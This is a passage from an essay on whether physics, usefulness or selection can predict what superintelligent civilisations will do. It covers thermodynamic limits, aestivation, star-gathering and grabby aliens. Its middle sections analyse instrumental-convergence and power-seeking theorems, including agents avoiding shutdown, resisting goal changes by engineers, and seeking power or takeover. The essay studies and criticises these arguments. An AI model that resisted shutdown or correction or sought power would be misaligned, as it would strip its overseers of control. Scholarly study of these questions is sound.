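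Krauss and Starkman objected that an accelerating universe never gets cold enough. Its horizon gives off faint radiation at a constant temperature, which Sandberg and colleagues calculate as 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Once a society has cooled to that temperature, each moment of experience uses a fixed amount of energy, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of moments.

Krauss and Starkman argue that the plan would fail even without acceleration. The sleepers need an alarm clock, for example, and every alarm clock eventually breaks. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports Dyson's reply that his core argument survives if the minds are analog computers, which use continuously varying quantities instead of digits. The book agrees, however, that the plan fails if the acceleration continues. The temperature floor is the more damaging objection, because better engineering can't remove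 it.

Even if the physics were settled, we couldn't infer from it what a civilisation with dwindling energy would do. Krauss and Starkman say that it could "live for the moment in high-powered luxury" or gradually simplify its minds until they lost consciousness. Dyson's plan also depends on preferences, since a mind content to forget would have no use for the ever-growing memory he wanted our descendants to have. He thought immortality hardly worthwhile for someone who must eventually erase every trace of their origins, so he proposed storing records in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which can hold more digits as the universe expands.

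### Sleeping until the universe is colder

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest that advanced civilisations may already exist but be asleep, which would explain why we see no aliens. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the cosmic background radiation, now at about 3 kelvin, will keep cooling for some 1.4 trillion years until it reaches the temperature of the cosmological horizon. A joule saved until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. By Sandberg and colleagues' figures, the energy in the Earth's mass would then power more computation than burning the observable universe would now. A civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should therefore collect its resources and shut down until the universe has cooled.

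The full gain would be hard to get. Near the final temperature, a civilisation the size of a supercluster would need about 100 quadrillion years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. The paper suggests 10⁻⁸ kelvin as a more realistic temperature, which the background will reach in about 270 billion years. Each joule would then still allow about 300 million times as many erasures as it does at 3 kelvin.

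The prediction combines claims about physics with claims about what the civilisation wants and how well it is organised:

| Premise | Kind | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a bit costs energy in proportion to temperature | Physics | Waiting saves nothing |
| The universe will go on cooling for over a trillion years | Physics | The best time to wake changes |
| Waste heat has to go into the background radiation | Physics | The civilisation can compute now without losing anything |
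| The civilisation wants as much computation as possible | Goal | It may stop when it has enough |
| It cares about the far future nearly as much as the present | Goal | It starts early |
| Its members can agree on a plan and keep to it | Organisation | Some of them wake early |

Sandberg and colleagues defend the premises about goals by arguing that nearly every aim benefits from more resources, and that the amount of information a civilisation can process is a good measure of how much value it can create. A patient civilisation would also lose little by waiting a long time, since nobody experiences the wait while asleep. But they acknowledge that some civilisations might want only a limited amount of something and be content to stay at home, and that the temperature wouldn't matter to a civilisation that could turn energy directly into whatever it values, without computing.

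The most effective criticism, however, concerns the physics. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accept Landauer's limit but deny that waste heat has to go into the background radiation. A civilisation can put it into anything that isn't yet as disordered as its energy allows. Physicists call this unused capacity for disorder negentropy, and using up one bit of it is enough to erase one bit of information, whatever the temperature of the background radiation.

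Two blocks of material show how this works. Suppose that each takes 1,000 joules to warm by one degree, and that one is at 400 kelvin and the other at 200. An engine running on the heat that flows between them can erase bits and put the resulting disorder into the colder block until both reach 300 kelvin. The number of bits it can erase is

$$N = \frac{1000}{k\ln 2}\,\ln\frac{300^2}{400 \times 200} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{25}$$

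The formula doesn't include the temperature of the background radiation, so waiting for that radiation to cool wouldn't improve the result. Today's universe is full of hot and cold things that a civilisation could use in this way.

Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting helps a civilisation only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it. Until then, it can compute without giving up any later gain. They warn that a more realistic model of the far future might remove the incentive to wait even after that point. The cooling sky gives a civilisation another reason to take control of more matter, since an insulated container can trap some of today's radiation and keep it warm while the sky cools. Their conclusion also applies to a civilisation that wants to make galaxy-sized works of art, because friction would use up negentropy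 just as correcting errors does.

Correcting one premise about physics thus changes the prediction from sleep to activity, although the civilisation's goal is the same. Changing the goal can alter the prediction just as much. A civilisation that wanted its first billion years to be as eventful as possible would have no reason to sleep, even if Sandberg and colleagues were right about waste heat.

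### Gathering stars before they drift away

Dark energy is the name for whatever makes the universe's expansion accelerate. In about 100 billion years, that expansion will have carried every star outside the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes our own, past the event horizon and out of reach. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, argues that an advanced civilisation would respond by spreading out quickly, enclosing the stars it found in shells, and using the stars' own energy to drive them back towards the civilisation's centre, where gravity would hold them.

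If all of a star's light went into moving it, a star of mass $M$ and power output $L$ would reach a speed of

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\Delta t}{M}}$$

after a time $\Delta t$. For a star like the Sun, that is 1.2% of the speed of light after a billion years. Mirrors that merely reflected the starlight in one direction would give it only about 0.007%, so the civilisation would have to throw off part of the star as propellant. Hooper leaves the method to the civilisation.

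The best stars to collect would have between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass. Heavier stars burn out too soon (one with twice the Sun's mass lasts less than 2 billion years), and lighter ones are too dim to pick up speed before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach. If the stars travelled at up to a tenth of the speed of light, the civilisation could collect them from as far as about 160 million light-years away. In 30 billion years, it would have several thousand times as much starlight as if it had stayed at home.

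Hooper assumes that astronomers roughly understand dark energy and that a highly advanced civilisation will try to maximise the energy it can use. He calls both assumptions modest. The second is his reason for predicting that the civilisation will move stars, but nothing in his calculation supports it.

Civilisations with other goals would respond differently to the same horizon. One that valued knowledge shared among all its members would gain little from distant colonies, because it would eventually lose contact with them. One that cared only about the number of happy beings could settle distant galaxies and let them drift away, since their inhabitants would be no less happy out of contact. Sandberg and colleagues add that a civilisation worried about invasion might welcome the universe's expansion, because it would carry its rivals farther away. Even with the exact distance to the horizon,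 a forecaster couldn't say whether a civilisation would gather stars, scatter colonies or stay where it was without knowing what it valued.

### If known physics is incomplete

All these limits rest on today's physics, which a superintelligence might correct. Physicists have been wrong about limits on computing before. In the 1950s John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must release at least $kT\ln 2$ of heat, but Landauer and Bennett later showed that only erasing information has to. Dyson's plan, by contrast, missed a limit that became known only when astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating.

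Some of the limits are much more secure than others. Any new theory would have to agree with the old ones wherever experiments have tested them, so a discovery is unlikely to let anyone send messages across the solar system faster than light. Claims about computing at 10⁻³⁰ kelvin extend known laws far beyond anything anyone has measured. Lloyd says that an exact figure for the ultimate laptop's memory would require a theory of quantum gravity, which nobody has. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* stresses that life's prospects depend on the nature of dark energy, which is also unknown. Krauss and Starkman mention that a civilisation might create new universes and send information into them, but consider this far more speculative than the rest of their argument.

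Different physics could also change a mind's best plan, as the discovery of acceleration did for Ćirković's imaginary civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues consider a universe whose expansion eventually tears everything apart. A civilisation there that wanted to compute as much as possible would have to use its energy before then. If instead the horizon gave off no radiation, a civilisation with the same goal should wait much longer than 1.4 trillion years, perhaps until matter began to decay.

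This uncertainty weakens any forecast that physics will prevent a superintelligence from doing something. But it doesn't make the mind's choices easier to predict from physics, because if a supposed limit turned out to be false, the mind would only have more options.

### When a limit predicts behaviour

Human brains are subject to all these limits, yet the limits are useless for predicting what people do, such as whether someone stays in a chair or gets up. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which would be enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at body temperature. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) notes that living things generally process information far more slowly than the Margolus–Levitin limit allows.

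Suppose a superintelligence has a modest goal, such as settling a list of mathematical conjectures, and that this requires erasing 10⁴⁰ bits. At Landauer's limit for 300 kelvin, the Sun gives off enough energy for this in less than a ten-millionth of a second. The superintelligence wouldn't need to collect stars or wait for the universe to cool, and knowing the limit wouldn't help anyone predict when it would start or what it would do afterwards.

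Now suppose the list takes 10⁷⁰ erasures. All the sunlight of the next 5 billion years could power only about 2 × 10⁶⁴ of them at 300 kelvin. The mind can't finish the list with that energy at that temperature, so if it still wants the answers, it will have to run colder, find other sources of energy, or redesign its calculations to erase less. Here the limit helps to predict the mind's behaviour, although it leaves several plans open, and it helps only because the forecaster knows what the mind wants and roughly how much computation that takes.

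A mind that wants as much of something as possible will reach a limit however large its resources are. Dyson, Sandberg and colleagues, and Hooper could make such definite predictions because they assumed unbounded goals: endless experience, the most computation, the most energy. Even then, the predictions are mainly about a mind's size, temperature and energy use. A mind that wanted to prove theorems and one that wanted to create happy beings might build the same cold shells around the same kinds of star. An astronomer who measured the heat from those shells might work out how many bits each mind could erase, but not which one was proving theorems.

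## Whether a mind's aims can be derived from physics or from usefulness

Predictions that civilisations will gather stars, or sleep until the universe cools, depend on assumptions about their goals. Forecasters would not need these assumptions if a law of nature or a general argument established what minds want. Some researchers have looked for such an argument in thermodynamics. Others start from the fact that a few things, such as energy, are useful for nearly any purpose.

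### Aims from entropy

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system are compatible with what an observer can see of it. Some researchers have proposed maximum entropy production, the idea that systems with energy flowing through them tend to produce entropy as fast as possible. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) mentions this idea as an attempt to explain how planets develop and how life began.

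Even if physical systems did tend to maximize entropy production, that would reveal little about what a mind wants. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on bare rock or runs a computer. People also slow entropy production on purpose, for example when they put out a forest fire.

Wissner-Gross and Freer look at possible futures instead. They start from the ordinary entropic force that makes a stretched rubber band pull back. Its long molecules have far more tangled arrangements than straight ones, so random jostling tends to tangle them. The strength of such a force is $F = T\,\nabla S$, where $T$ is the temperature and $\nabla S$ is how steeply the entropy rises in a given direction. Wissner-Gross and Freer replace $S$ with a "causal path entropy" $S_c$, which measures how varied a system's possible paths are over the next $\tau$ seconds:

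$$F(X_0,\tau) = T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\Big|_{X_0}$$

Here $X_0$ is the system's present state, $T_c$ sets the strength of the force and $\tau$ sets how far ahead it looks.

For example, a token in a corridor of seven squares moves one square left or right each turn and may not leave the corridor. From the middle square it has eight possible paths over three turns, but from an end square it has only three. A force towards more varied futures would push the token to the middle.

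Wissner-Gross and Freer applied their force in four simulations. It pushed a particle in a box towards the centre. It made a rolling cart swing a hanging pole upright and balance it, apparently because an upright pole can fall to any other angle with little effort. In the other two simulations, discs completed tasks that nobody had given them as goals. In one, a puzzle based on tests of chimpanzees and crows, a disc too wide to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc inside. In the other, two discs in separate compartments lined up and pushed down together on the two handles of a string, which brought an object within their reach.

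Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* reports a much broader conjecture by Wissner-Gross, that intelligent behaviour in general arises from an agent's effort to keep its future freedom of action. If that were true, it would apply to superintelligences too.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment: Causal entropic forces*, objects that the formula doesn't explain even the simulations. He treats each of them as a series of short time steps with a random kick at every step. The entropy of the possible paths is then just the sum of the uncertainties that the kicks add:

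$$S(x_0) = s_0 + s_1 + \dots + s_{T-1}$$

If the kicks are equally strong everywhere, as they are in these simulations, the sum is the same for every starting point $x_0$, so the entropy has no slope and there is no force. In the corridor, three coin tosses have eight possible outcomes wherever the token starts. The starting square mattered only because the count left out paths that run through a wall. Kappen accepts that walls that absorbed the particle could make the starting point matter, but Wissner-Gross and Freer specify that the particle bounces off the walls.

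Kappen also considers continuous time, in which the entropy of the paths is infinite. A forecaster could then measure it only relative to some reference motion, which Wissner-Gross and Freer never specify. Kappen allows that the tool and cooperation results might hold if the calculation tracked only some of the moving parts, but he sees no similar way to save the results for the particle and the pole.

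A corrected formula would still not be a law like gravity. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose which parts of each system the force would act on. They applied it to the cart but not the pole, and to the large disc but not the two small ones. They suggest that a real agent might estimate the force by sampling possible futures from a model of the world it has learned. Keeping futures open would then be a goal of some agents, and a forecaster would have to find out which.

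People often don't aim to keep as many options open as possible. Someone who spends an hour reading in a chair would have more paths open to her if she stood by the door, and a monk who takes lifelong vows gives up most of the futures he could have had. A forecaster would also need a value for the time horizon $\tau$, because a mind that keeps its options open for the next minute may act very differently from one that does so for the next billion years.

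*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) presents the principle more modestly, as a statement about the observer's ignorance. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's preferences treats all its future paths as equally likely. This makes some next moves more likely than others, because more paths begin with them. The assumption is a reasonable first guess, but the observer should drop it on learning, for example, that the agent wants to sit and read.

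### Intelligence and moral truth

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow illustrates this with an arbitrarily intelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron.

A common definition of intelligence makes the thesis plausible. Sotala reports in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected 70 definitions and summarized them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition doesn't specify the goals, so a machine could score highly on it while pursuing something pointless or cruel.

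Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, can argue against the thesis. If cruelty is wrong, a mind much better than people at finding truths should discover this, as it would discover a theorem. If fully understanding why cruelty is wrong would also move a mind to avoid it, then as minds became more capable, their aims would become more alike.

The argument works only if moral truths exist, intelligence is enough to find them, and knowing them changes what a mind wants. Many philosophers doubt the first condition, but the third is a problem even for people who accept the other two. A con man may understand very well that fraud is wrong, and understanding his victims' trust makes him better at exploiting it. A moral realist can answer that the con man doesn't fully understand, or that a mind indifferent to moral truth isn't fully rational. But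 that answer gives "rational" a richer meaning than Legg and Hutter gave "intelligent". A machine could exceed every human at planning, science and persuasion, and so be a superintelligence, without being rational in that sense.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes an informal test of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he calls far from the best. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. But the model had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so its agreement with human morality doesn't show that minds reach the same morality independently. A reply about an imaginary case is also weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the power to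 act.

Even if superintelligences were certain to converge on the moral truth, a forecaster would have to know that truth to predict what they would do. If the truth is that minds should create as much happiness as possible, superintelligences might fill galaxies with happy beings. If it is that they should not disturb other creatures and places, they might never leave home. Philosophers have disagreed about such questions for more than two thousand years, and a superintelligence might settle on an answer that none of them has thought of.

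### Means that suit almost any goal

Even if superintelligences could want almost anything, forecasters might still be able to predict the means they would use. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps with a final goal. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 argued that a few instrumental goals help with nearly every final goal, a thesis called instrumental convergence. A machine that wants to calculate digits of π can calculate more of them if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, becomes more intelligent, and acquires better technology and more resources. The same things would help a machine that wants to paint the Nike symbol on the Moon.

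Bostrom's statement of the thesis moves from the claim that these things would be useful to most agents to the claim that most agents will probably pursue them. Gallow thinks this a bad inference. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, he writes, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Suppose that some resource would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal by $\Delta p$, that the agent values the goal at $V$, and that getting the resource would cost it $c$. It has reason to pursue the resource only if

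$$\Delta p \times V > c$$

Gallow's example, a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, fails this test. Building a better computer first would hardly improve its chances of success and would make you wait longer. But new sources of energy could greatly improve a mind's chances if its goal takes more computation than sunlight can power.

Some people told Gallow that a superintelligence would nearly always pursue resources because the costs of acquiring them would be so low. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low already assumes something about its desires. He is right about costs such as harm to people, which matter only to an agent that cares about them. But greater ability does reduce the time and energy that most projects take, and most goals give an agent other uses for both. The argument from low costs is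 therefore better than Gallow allows, though it can't show that a superintelligence will ignore the harm it does.

Convergence arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that neither of the accounts he examines supports a dangerous form of convergence. On one of them, an action promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved, but that depends on what the action is compared with. If the goal is to get milk, buying a van makes success more likely than doing nothing does, but perhaps less likely than walking to the shop.

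### Counting goals at a fork

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tries to replace such examples with proofs. It studies Markov decision processes, models made up of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. An agent with an optimal policy always takes the actions that earn the most reward over time.

Suppose that a machine comes to a fork. The left path leads to one end state. The right path leads to two, and the machine can choose between them when it gets there. It will stay forever in whichever end state it reaches, and nobody knows which it would prefer. If the three rewards come independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state has the same chance of having the highest reward. Two of the three are on the right, so

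$$P(\text{right is best}) = \frac{2}{3}$$

With 999 end states on the right, the probability would be 99.9%. If the left path represents being switched off, a machine whose goal we know nothing about will probably avoid it, because it leads to only one outcome and staying on leads to many.

Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't require the rewards to be independent. It applies to any set of rewards, across every way of assigning them to the states. If the rewards at the fork are 5, 3 and 1, there are six arrangements, and the right path is best in four of them. When one set of outcomes contains a copy of another, and certain other conditions hold, at least as many arrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The theorem doesn't guarantee any particular majority.

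The same paper defines power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent can collect from state $s$ if its goal is $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the current state, and averages over possible goals. The discount rate $\gamma$ sets how much the agent values later rewards. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can stay in whichever of two states it prefers has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

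In *Pac-Man*, a larger example, walking into a ghost ends the game in a single final state, while staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach. Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions therefore make it best in the long run to avoid dying immediately, including functions unrelated to the game's real score. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthened the result. In a small model where being switched off is one of four states the agent can settle in, at least three-quarters of the ways to arrange rewards among those states favour avoiding it. In *Pac-Man*, perhaps only one reward function in a million would favour immediate death.

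These proofs apply to agents that choose perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. They also count every arrangement of rewards equally, though Turner and colleagues point out that some may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward. Different likelihoods can reverse the result. Suppose engineers have trained the machine at the fork to favor the left path, so that its reward there can be anywhere from 0 to 2 with equal probability, while the other two rewards still lie between 0 and 1. The probability that the right path is best then falls from two-thirds to one-third, even though the fork is the same.

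Turner and colleagues go further, conjecturing without proof that agents which care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most goals.

### What random desires favour

Gallow asks what can be predicted about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if her desires are sampled at random from all those she could have. He represents her desires by assigning a number to each way the world could turn out, and draws each number independently.

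This predicts nothing about a one-off choice between two actions, because Sia's desires are as likely to favour one as the other, whatever the actions are. At the fork, if a coin toss decided between the two end states on the right, she would go right only half the time. The two-thirds probability depends on her being able to choose the better of the two after she arrives.

When Sia has three or more actions to choose from, Gallow finds a bias towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose that one action has a certain outcome and the other two are coin tosses, each between two further outcomes. A coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, and averages tend to be middling, so each toss is less likely than the certain outcome to be the best option. If the strengths of Sia's desires follow a bell curve, she picks the certain outcome about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if there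 were no bias, a difference too small to help much with forecasting.

Like Turner and colleagues, Gallow finds that when Sia faces a series of choices, there is a bias towards actions that leave her more choices later. But he argues that this isn't the same as a bias towards power or survival, and he finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. Killing or disempowering people could even reduce Sia's options, because she would have fewer agents to interact with.

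Gallow's sampling can also be criticized. Because he draws the number for each possible world independently, we can't infer anything about Sia's desire for a world with a million and one paperclips from her desire for a world with a million. Almost no goal that people discuss is like this. A machine that wants paperclips usually prefers more of them, and a machine that wants more of almost anything has a use for energy and materials. A defender of convergence can therefore say that Gallow missed the bias towards resources because he left out the goals that produce it. The defender would then have to explain why superintelligences are likely to have such goals, which neither physics nor the definition of intelligence explains.

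Gallow does confirm Bostrom's claim that agents tend to preserve their desires. To see why, suppose Sia goes right at the fork, but somebody replaces her desires with unrelated ones before she chooses between the two end states. Judged by her present desires, her later choice is then no better than a coin toss. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, she can expect 2/3 if she keeps her desires and 1/2 if she loses them.

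This tendency has exceptions. Gallow imagines that Sia's only goal is to push the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pushing either button makes her want only to push the other. Pushing the left button therefore advances her current goal but makes her abandon it. She would keep the goal by pushing the right button, but that push wouldn't count toward it.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has, because before the change it has not yet failed, and afterwards it no longer has the goal. This is persuasive if the goal simply fades, but less so if the agent has to decide today whether to let engineers reprogram it tomorrow, because today it still has the goal and can see that reprogramming would make success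 less likely.

### Wanting power and taking it

Thorstad argues that convergence would have to be very strong to make superintelligences likely to take over the world, leading them to seek power so intensely that success meant permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, discusses a critic's similar point that AI systems might want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction.

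Supporters of the orthogonality thesis reply that it gives no reason to expect a machine to share Thorstad's scruples. He accepts that machines will probably have some goals that people don't want them to have, but notes that a machine could have such a flaw and be harmless, for example if it slightly overvalued green tea. He thinks nobody has shown that the flaws will be severe. This criticizes the arguments for danger but gives no reason to expect safety.

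He objects to the theorem by imagining that engineers replace the single switched-off state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that a machine can enter but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Dreamland now offers more outcomes than the rest of the world, so by the same counting argument, going there is the best choice for most goals. If this is right, telling a dangerous machine about Dreamland is an easy way to make it safe. If it is wrong because an intelligent machine would recognise that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then counting states was never a good way to predict whether the machine would avoid being switched off.

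Dreamland weakens forecasts based on the theorem, though it doesn't refute the mathematics. The number of states in a model depends on how finely the modeller divides the world. A machine that wants to preserve coral reefs has no reason to care whether it is counting its fifth sheep or its sixth, but it may care a great deal about what happens to the reefs after it has been switched off, which a model with a single off state leaves out.

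Thorstad also objects that rearranging an agent's values doesn't tell us what the agent will do. If it values being switched off at 3 and everything else at no more than 2, it will switch itself off, even if most rearrangements of those numbers would have kept it running. The objection is clearly right about an agent whose values are known. But before an agent is built, knowing that most arrangements would keep it running would help us predict what it will do if training were equally likely to produce any of them. Whether training is like that depends on how people make minds, which the theorem doesn't address.

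Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also uses decision theory, but is more sympathetic to the thesis. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but warns that the claim may be of limited use for prediction, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. Suppose a superintelligence can build either a swarm of mirrors around the Sun or a network of telescopes. The mirrors give it more power if it wants to lift gas from the Sun, and the telescopes give it more if it wants to map distant galaxies. A forecaster who doesn't know its goal can't tell which option gives it more power. This would be less of a problem if a third option gave the superintelligence control of nearly everything, since it could then build both.

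### As many observer-moments as possible

Ćirković's conjecture that an intelligent community tends to maximise its total number of observer-moments is also an argument from usefulness. Ćirković expects an advanced civilisation to seek the largest total because he considers it a necessary precondition for maximising any other existential or creative goal. He writes the total as

$$\Theta = \int_{t_{\min}}^{t_{\max}} N(t)\,\langle\sigma(t)\rangle\,dt$$

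where $N(t)$ is the number of observers at time $t$ and $\langle\sigma(t)\rangle$ is the average density of their observer-moments. The civilisation lasts from $t_{\min}$ to $t_{\max}$, and its preferred history is one that satisfies $\delta\Theta = 0$, meaning that small changes to the history would not alter the total.

Physicists use equations of this form to calculate the paths of light rays and planets, and they know which quantity to put in the equation because they have tested its predictions against observations. But nobody has tested $\Theta$ against the history of any civilisation. Ćirković calls the conjecture highly uncertain and offers it as a working hypothesis.

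His reason for it supports only the weaker conclusion that a civilisation needs some observer-moments, because it needs living composers to write symphonies. It doesn't follow that it needs as many as possible. Beyond a certain number, more composers might only take energy away from the orchestras. Humans don't clearly fit the conjecture either, since people in most rich countries have too few children to replace themselves, although they could afford more.

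Ćirković guards against such cases by adding "ceteris paribus", or other things being equal. Maximizing observer-moments need only be one of a community's goals, and he suggests treating its other goals as constraints. This makes the conjecture easier to accept but much less useful for prediction. A community could limit itself to 10 billion people because it values wilderness, otherwise have as many observer-moments as it can, and still satisfy the conjecture. The Sun's whole output could supply about 4 × 10²⁴ people at 100 watts each, some 400 trillion times as many. A forecaster who knew the conjecture but not that the community valued wilderness would overestimate its population by that factor.

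The conjecture doesn't determine what kind of observers there will be. A billion minds running at ordinary speed and a hundred million running ten times as fast could have the same total. Ćirković mentions that the number of observers might fall sharply if individuals merged into a collective consciousness. Communities that tried to maximise their numbers might come to outnumber the rest, but that would result from competition between communities and wouldn't make any particular community more likely to want to maximise its numbers.

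## Whether competition makes expansion predictable, and what the sky shows

Competition could make expansion predictable even if most minds don't want to expand. Suppose that 1,000 superintelligences arise in different places. All but one are content with a single star, and the other settles a million galaxies of 100 million stars each. It then holds 10¹⁴ stars, while the rest hold 999 between them. We should expect any one of these minds to stay at home, but a star picked at random from those in use almost certainly belongs to the expander.

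According to the selection argument, the minds that spread will end up with most of the resources, whatever most minds want. The argument is a much better guide to how the universe will eventually look than to what any particular mind will do.

### Life at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out how selection would shape colonists who all come from one place. Each colony grows for a while at an "oasis", a star or other site with useful resources, and then launches seeds, small craft that try to start new colonies further out. Nobody enforces property rights, so whoever lands first keeps the oasis.

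Let $G$ be the average number of new colonies that each colony founds, $x$ the distance from one generation to the next, and $T$ the time between them. After many generations, the colonists at the front will be those that achieve

$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{such that} \quad G \ge 1$$

Suppose each colony at the front founds two successors. A colony that launched its seeds a little earlier would have fewer resources and might found only 1.5, but its descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. Colonies would therefore launch earlier and earlier until each only just replaced itself, because any lineage that launched sooner would die out. A colony might launch a trillion seeds of which one survives, so tough seeds are very valuable. Hanson calculates that a million seeds that can penetrate twice as far are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

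Hanson gets these predictions without assuming that the first colonists wanted to go fast. But selection acts on what colonists do, and different final goals can lead to the same behaviour. A mind that wants to fill the universe with happy beings could spread as fast as possible first and create them later. If it loses little by waiting, a rival that cares only about spreading gains hardly any advantage. A forecaster might then know how fast colonists will spread without knowing what they will do with the stars they reach.

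Some astronomers have used selection to predict the opposite. Hanson quotes Michael Papagiannis, who argued in 1984 that only civilisations that give up material growth will survive the limits of their own star systems. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves once they have powerful enough weapons, leaving peaceful ones to settle the galaxy slowly. These arguments are weaker than Hanson's because they allow almost no exceptions. A single expansionist civilisation that avoided destroying itself could take most of the galaxy. Sagan and Newman themselves say that restraint must extend, with very high precision, to every state and individual.

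### What selection needs

Selection can shape behaviour only if colonists differ in ways that affect how they spread, if they pass those differences on, and if they keep competing. People and animals meet all three conditions, but superintelligences might not.

Variation is the most doubtful condition for selection. Hanson assumes that colonists' values are diverse or change easily, but in an online message about the paper, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (April 1998), he admitted that it wasn't clear how much they would mutate. A digital mind could check each copy of itself against the original. Suppose it sends one copy to each of the galaxy's 100 billion stars. If one copy in a million has a different goal, selection will have 100,000 deviants to work on, but if the error rate is one in 10¹⁵, there will probably be none.

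Inheritance is easier to secure, since agents generally have reason to preserve their goals. But exact copying, which ensures inheritance, also removes variation. If all the colonists descend from one mind that copies itself perfectly, there are no differences for selection to act on, and they will travel at whatever speed that mind chose.

Selection also needs many generations. *Space races*, a study of how to settle the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops and so have many generations to evolve. A civilisation that sent probes over much longer distances would have only a few. *Eternity in six hours* describes such a plan, in which a civilisation launches a very large number of probes directly at other galaxies. Most of those galaxies would be only a generation or two from the original mind, so its goals would matter more than selection at the frontier.

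Rivalry could end if one mind took control. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word "singleton" for a single superintelligence that dominates the planet. If such a mind controlled every launch from its home, no faster competitor could set off from there. Lasting coordination among many minds would have the same effect, if they could negotiate it. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, writes that our descendants' conduct depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. He writes that biologists can predict a good deal from selection because genes, creatures and tribes coordinate only locally.

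Coordination would be hard to restore once it had failed. In an earlier message, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (March 1998), Hanson argues that the resources needed to catch colonists who get ahead by breaking an agreed speed limit grow roughly exponentially with their lead. If each extra light-year doubled the resources needed, a lead of 10 light-years would multiply them by about 1,000. Policing a frontier therefore looks hopeless, though a singleton wouldn't have to do it if every colony was an exact copy that wanted to obey.

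However, a singleton controls only its own region, so it can't stop a mind in a distant galaxy from expanding. If it doesn't expand too, it may end up surrounded. Among minds that arise separately, the ones that expand would take most of the space, though this isn't evolution, because these minds don't inherit anything from one another.

### The grabby aliens model

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, turned this idea into a model with three parameters. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a fixed speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. Civilisations that don't do all of this are "quiet". The chance that a grabby civilisation has arisen in a given region by time $t$ after the Big Bang rises as

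$$\left(\frac{t}{k}\right)^n$$

unless another one gets there first. The third parameter is the expansion speed $s$.

| Parameter | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $n$, how steeply the chance rises with time | The timing of life's history on Earth | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| $k$, the timescale, which sets how often grabby civilisations arise | The date at which humans appeared, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang | Birth rate known to within roughly a factor of two |
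| $s$, the speed of expansion | No alien-controlled regions in our sky | More than half the speed of light |

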